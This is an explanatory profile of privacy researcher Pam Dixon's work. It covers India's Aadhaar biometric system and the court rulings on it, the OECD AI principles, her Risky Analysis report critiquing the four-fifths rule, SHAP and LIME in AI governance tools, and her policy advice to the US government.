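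She also criticized the United States, which had no general federal law on biometrics. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from disclosing personal records without consent, but it has twelve exceptions, and agencies can add more disclosures through a fairly loose process. Illinois had the strongest state law, which requires private companies to get consent before they collect biometrics and lets people sue companies that don't.

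Dixon mainly recommended that governments write the rules before they build the technology. She also wanted "do no harm" to be a basic principle of identity systems, so that governments could not use them to discriminate or to deny people services improperly. She wanted engineers to design the systems to limit abuse, even by a later government. Her model was a 1997 Ontario law that required officials to encrypt welfare recipients' fingerprint scans, destroy the originals and keep the data separate from other databases.

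Dixon cites Estonia as a country that put policy first, saying it already had the EU's rules when it introduced its digital identity system. But Estonia began issuing digital identity cards in 2002, two years before it joined the EU. It did have its own data protection law from 1996, so the example still supports her point. Estonia's cards also rely on a chip and PIN codes, which, unlike a fingerprint, can be replaced if someone steals them.

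### The government's case and the Supreme Court

The Indian government argued that Aadhaar helped the poor. Many Indians had no reliable identity papers, and corrupt officials and middlemen could claim benefits in the names of people who were dead or had never existed. A number tied to a fingerprint would make this fraud harder and let the government pay people directly. Dixon acknowledges that other researchers credited Aadhaar with bringing poor people into the banking system and reducing losses from benefit programs. But biometrics can't stop a shopkeeper from scanning a customer's finger and handing over less grain than the customer is due.

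Two months after Dixon's article appeared, India's Supreme Court ruled that Indians have a fundamental right to privacy. In September 2018, it upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one. The majority accepted that the government could require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax, because the system collected fairly little data and served an important purpose. But the court ended compulsory links to bank accounts and mobile phones, and barred schools from requiring the number for admission. The dissenter, Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Act.

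WPF says the judgment cites Dixon's article. The citation is probably in Chandrachud's dissent, which is much closer to her view that the system lacked adequate safeguards. If so, it shows that a senior judge found her work useful, but not that it affected the outcome.

Parliament amended the law in 2019 to let banks and phone companies accept Aadhaar from customers who choose to use it. In 2023 it passed the general data protection law that Dixon had called for, and the government issued detailed rules in November 2025. Most duties on organizations don't begin until 2027. The law also lets the government exempt its own agencies and reuse data it already holds to provide benefits, so it may do little to limit the government uses of Aadhaar that worried Dixon most.

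## How did Dixon come to AI governance, and what does she argue?

Dixon had already written about machine learning in *The Scoring of America*, but her work on AI policy really began in 2018, when the OECD assembled a group of experts to draft principles for trustworthy AI. She was one of more than 50 members, so it is hard to tell how much of the text is hers. The OECD adopted the principles in May 2019. Some biographies date the principles to 2018, probably through confusion with the expert group, which World Privacy Forum (2025) dates to that year.

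Under the principles, the people who build and run AI systems should make those systems fair, explainable, secure and accountable. The principles are not binding, and they don't specify how to measure fairness or explain a system's output. Most of Dixon's later work on AI is about these practical questions.

She has stayed involved at the OECD. In 2022 she was leading the AI work of the civil society council that advises it, according to an OECD event biography, *Pam Dixon*. The OECD's undated profile, *Pam Dixon*, also lists her in expert groups on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents and AI futures. By March 2025 she was on the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that had merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

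### The tools that are supposed to check AI

Dixon's main work on AI is *Risky Analysis*, a long report from December 2023 that she wrote with Kate Kaye, a journalist and WPF's deputy director. The report examines AI governance tools, by which Kaye and Dixon (2023) mean anything short of a law that helps people map, measure or manage the risks of an AI system to make the system trustworthy.

They sorted the tools into six types. Practical guidance gives general advice. Self-assessment questions give an agency a checklist, as in an Australian guide to automated decisions. A procedural framework sets out steps, such as the three approval stages for an algorithm at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. A technical framework describes how to test a system, and technical code or software runs the tests. The last type produces a score or classification, such as a risk level. Many tools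 combine several types.

Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 tools and related projects, 18 of which fully met their definition. They also read research from 2017 to 2023 on methods for measuring fairness and explaining AI decisions, and picked out three methods that researchers had criticized: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. Seven of the 18 tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of these.

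### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a company hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women. The ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths (0.8), so the rule flags possible discrimination.

The rule is only a first check. Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the rule can still count as evidence of discrimination, and one that fails may not, partly because the number of applicants matters. If a company hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but a single different decision could close or reverse the gap. If it hires 60% of 10,000 men and 50% of 10,000 women, it passes with a ratio of 0.83, even though the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. In June 2023, the head of the US agency that enforces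 the guidelines warned employers against relying on the 80% threshold alone.

Programmers have nevertheless built the threshold into fairness software, and people use that software outside hiring and outside the United States. The 80% figure has no special authority there, and equal rates may not be the right goal. A good test for breast cancer, for example, will flag far more women than men. Some software also tries to remove the gap. AI Fairness 360, IBM's free toolkit, includes an algorithm that edits the input data to make different groups look more alike.

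A system can also pass the rule and still treat some people badly. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for jobs at a company. It hires 60 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 60 white women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 45%, and so do Black and white applicants, so the company passes on sex and on race. But a Black woman is half as likely to be hired as a Black man. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering".

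### SHAP and LIME

SHAP estimates how much each fact about a person contributed to a model's prediction. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. In SHAP, the players are facts such as income, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for that person and its average prediction.

Suppose a lending model's average score is 50, and it gives one applicant 60 based on her income and debts. With only her income, the model would have given her 70. With only her debts, it would have given her 45. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after debts, so its SHAP value is the average, 17.5. Debts subtract 5 points if they come first and 10 if they come second, for an average of 7.5. Together, income and debts add 10 points, the difference between her score and the average.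 The number of combinations doubles with each extra fact, so 30 facts have more than a billion combinations, and software usually has to approximate.

The results look more precise than they are. Someone has to decide which facts count as separate players, and adding one that overlaps with another, such as neighborhood with income, can change all the numbers. The contributions also describe the model, not the world, so a large contribution from income does not mean a raise would get the applicant her loan. In one survey that Kaye and Dixon cite, many data scientists who used SHAP tools could not accurately describe what the values meant, and some trusted the tools partly because they were popular.

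LIME, a method from 2016, explains a single decision by making many slightly altered copies of the input. It runs the model on the copies and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula can describe that decision fairly well but still be a poor guide to the rest of the model. Because LIME makes the copies at random, running it twice can give different explanations of the same decision.

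Both methods can also be fooled. The altered inputs often don't resemble real people, so a dishonest company could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but produces fair results on the altered inputs. Researchers have demonstrated such an attack. Some scholars Kaye and Dixon cite would avoid the problem in high-stakes decisions by using models simple enough for people to read directly.

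Kaye and Dixon call the problematic uses "off-label", the medical term for prescribing a drug for a use regulators have not approved. The term fits the four-fifths rule well but fits SHAP and LIME less well, because their inventors designed them to explain the predictions of complicated models. The complaint against them is mostly that they do this unreliably.

### How strong is the finding?

The seven tools use the measures in very different ways:

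| Tool | Measure | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's bidding terms for AI projects | LIME | A mention as a possible explanation tool |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values | A detailed workbook section |
| India's paper on responsible AI | SHAP, LIME | A mention |
| Singapore's Veritas guidance for finance | Four-fifths rule, SHAP, LIME, fairness software | References to all of them, with a warning that SHAP and LIME may introduce bias |
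| Singapore's AI Verify software | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | A plugin that runs SHAP; AI Fairness 360 in the 2022 pilot |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | AI Fairness 360 | A mention as an example of guidance |
| OECD's catalogue of AI tools | All three | 15 entries |

AI Verify is the clearest case of a tool that runs one of the measures. The American framework only mentions AI Fairness 360, which contains several methods besides the one that Kaye and Dixon object to. Without the American and Chilean documents, the share would fall from 39% to 28%. With only 18 tools, each one changes the result by more than five percentage points, and the 18 are not a random sample of the world's AI governance tools.

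The share could also understate how many of the tools are poor, because a tool can avoid all three measures by being vague. The 18 tools include the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a general statement of what people should expect from automated systems. Such a document is unlikely to recommend a bad formula, but it also gives engineers little guidance.

Some of the report's counts are confusing. Kaye and Dixon give the number of problematic entries in the OECD catalogue as both 12 and 15. The first figure covers entries related to SHAP or LIME, and the second adds three fairness packages. But at least two of the 12, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, have a different purpose. They estimate how much each training example is worth to a model. Kaye and Dixon also count six tools from national governments that mention SHAP or LIME, but the appendix shows four. The other two are probably the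 development bank's handbook and the OECD catalogue.

Press coverage made the finding sound stronger. VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools included "faulty fixes", and Andrews wrote in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that more than a third had "critical flaws". Kaye was more careful, telling Andrews that WPF did not know enough about the Singapore finance tool to say how much the four-fifths rule affected its results. The report is good evidence that questionable methods had reached official guidance in several countries, but it does not show how often agencies used them or whether anyone was harmed.

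### The OECD's reply and WPF's remedies

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the OECD agreed with the report's concerns and was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool. She said it could not vet every tool in its catalogue and did not endorse any of them. That is a reasonable position for a library, but some officials will probably take a listing as a recommendation anyway.

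According to Andrews, Dixon helped create the catalogue. Her biography in *Risky Analysis* lists her OECD posts but not this role, although the report asks the makers of AI tools to disclose their interests. Her part in the catalogue doesn't seem to have softened the report, which counts it among the seven problem cases. VentureBeat pointed out that Microsoft, IBM and Google help make or distribute such tools and also build many of the AI systems the tools measure. Neither VentureBeat nor Andrews quotes a reply from IBM or any other company.

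Kaye and Dixon want every tool to come with basic documentation covering who made and funded it, when it was made, how it performed in tests, and where people should and should not use it. They also want developers to test their tools, including by trying to trick them, and to keep improving them in a cycle borrowed from ISO 9001, an international quality management standard. The documentation would cost little to produce and would directly address the misuse of the four-fifths rule. ISO 9001 would help less because it covers how an organization manages its work, so a company could follow it closely and still choose a poor measure of fairness.

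They asked the OECD to lead in setting good practice for catalogues, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, to lead in developing ways to test the tools. Dixon told VentureBeat that concentrated effort could bring meaningful improvements within six months.

### Scores, evidence and older privacy law

Kaye and Dixon see the history of consumer scores as a warning. Outside credit reporting, thousands of scores went unregulated and became what the two call "analytical plumbing", running unseen in the background of businesses. They think the same could happen to AI governance tools, which are already common. Few of these tools have been seriously tested, and some produce scores. An official who sees a low risk score may not ask how the tool calculated it.

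The comparison is useful but imperfect. Unlike most consumer scores, many AI governance tools are public documents or open-source code, so Kaye and Dixon could trace the 80% threshold through them. This public access should also make bad measures easier to fix.

Dixon also wants governments to gather evidence before they settle on rules. She complained to WhatIsMyIPAddress that many proposals for fixing privacy "literally have never undergone a single test". Notes to the same interview, in Play Podcasts' *Privacy is Dead*, mention an FDA case study of an AI-driven heart pump whose performance changed significantly after it was first deployed. A single test before sale would miss such a change.

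These two arguments are in some tension, because the history of consumer scores suggests acting early, while a demand for evidence can become a reason to wait. Dixon told WhatIsMyIPAddress that AI needs guardrails even though nobody yet knows what they should look like, and that governments need to act, but carefully. She leaves largely open how much evidence a government needs before it makes a rule binding, which is what supporters and opponents of early regulation mostly disagree about.

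Her third argument is about older privacy law, most of which goes back to the Fair Information Practices, a short set of American principles from 1973 that the OECD restated in 1980. The principles did not provide for privacy agencies, but countries learned from experience that they needed them. Kaye and Dixon want AI policy to keep what worked, such as the right to have errors corrected and a formal process for disputes. But Dixon believes the old principles are nearing the end of their usefulness, and she says she doesn't yet know what will replace them.

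AI makes at least two of the problems worse. An auditor checking whether a system treats racial groups equally usually needs to know people's race, which privacy law may discourage companies from collecting. Privacy law also mostly gives rights to individuals, but some data exposes a whole group. If a few members of a small tribe give their DNA to a research database, AI may be able to identify tribe members even if the researchers removed the names, and one person's consent does not protect the others. The Privacy Law Scholars Conference accepted Dixon's paper on "collective privacy" in 2024, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance*.

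### Canada and Chile

WPF followed the report with a series on how governments use these tools. Canada has required federal agencies to assess their automated decision systems since April 2019. Officials answer a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at the higher levels. The agencies publish the results. WPF interviewed officials who designed the assessment and others who had to complete it, and reported that the designers had since updated its questions, requirements and scoring.

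Canada's experience complicates Dixon's view that evidence should come first. The government made the assessment compulsory with little evidence of how well it would work, then revised it based on what it learned. This approach seems sensible when a rule is easy to follow and change. It would be riskier for a rule that wrote a specific formula into law, such as the 80% threshold.

In Chile, WPF looked at the agency that oversees social security and medical insurance, which was using the government's new template for buying AI systems. Officials struggled to decide how much weight to give a vendor's price against newer criteria such as discriminatory impact. Chile's guidance also tells the buying agency to choose the fairness measures itself rather than leave this to the vendor. Kaye and Dixon approved, since a vendor could otherwise pick a test that its product passes. But an agency needs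 enough technical knowledge to choose well.

According to the World Privacy Forum's *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*, Kaye has continued this research and presented a paper at a European conference on AI fairness about what happens when governments use the tools.

### Advice to Washington

In February 2024, the World Privacy Forum (WPF) joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits that NIST had set up. A year later, the Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan. In comments that Dixon signed in March 2025, WPF urged the administration to fund and staff the consortium's work. Dixon was worried because the American institute had been absent from discussions at the Paris AI summit that February, where other countries' institutes were prominent.

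The comments also called for funding to develop better AI governance tools and ways to test them, and for published technical standards for each AI-enabled medical device. They predicted that AI governance will be automated and carried out at scale. This prediction is compatible with the warning about automated shortcuts in *Risky Analysis*, because a flawed measure does more damage when software uses it to check thousands of AI systems, which makes testing the software more important.

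The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, called for convening the consortium, now named the NIST AI Consortium, to develop better ways of measuring AI. This was close to what WPF had asked for, though thousands of others had also sent comments. The center was still active in January 2026, when it used NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask for advice on securing AI agents. It is less clear how much the consortium has done.

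Dixon has also debated people who are wary of new regulation. In June 2025 she joined a panel with Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. According to the Federalist Society's *Does Privacy Exist in an AI World?*, the panel was about how to protect personal data when AI systems need so much of it, and what a privacy law designed for AI might look like.

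She does not appear to have published a major report on AI in 2026, or taken a public position on whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. She supports the safety institutes because she sees a need for better testing and for American influence among them.
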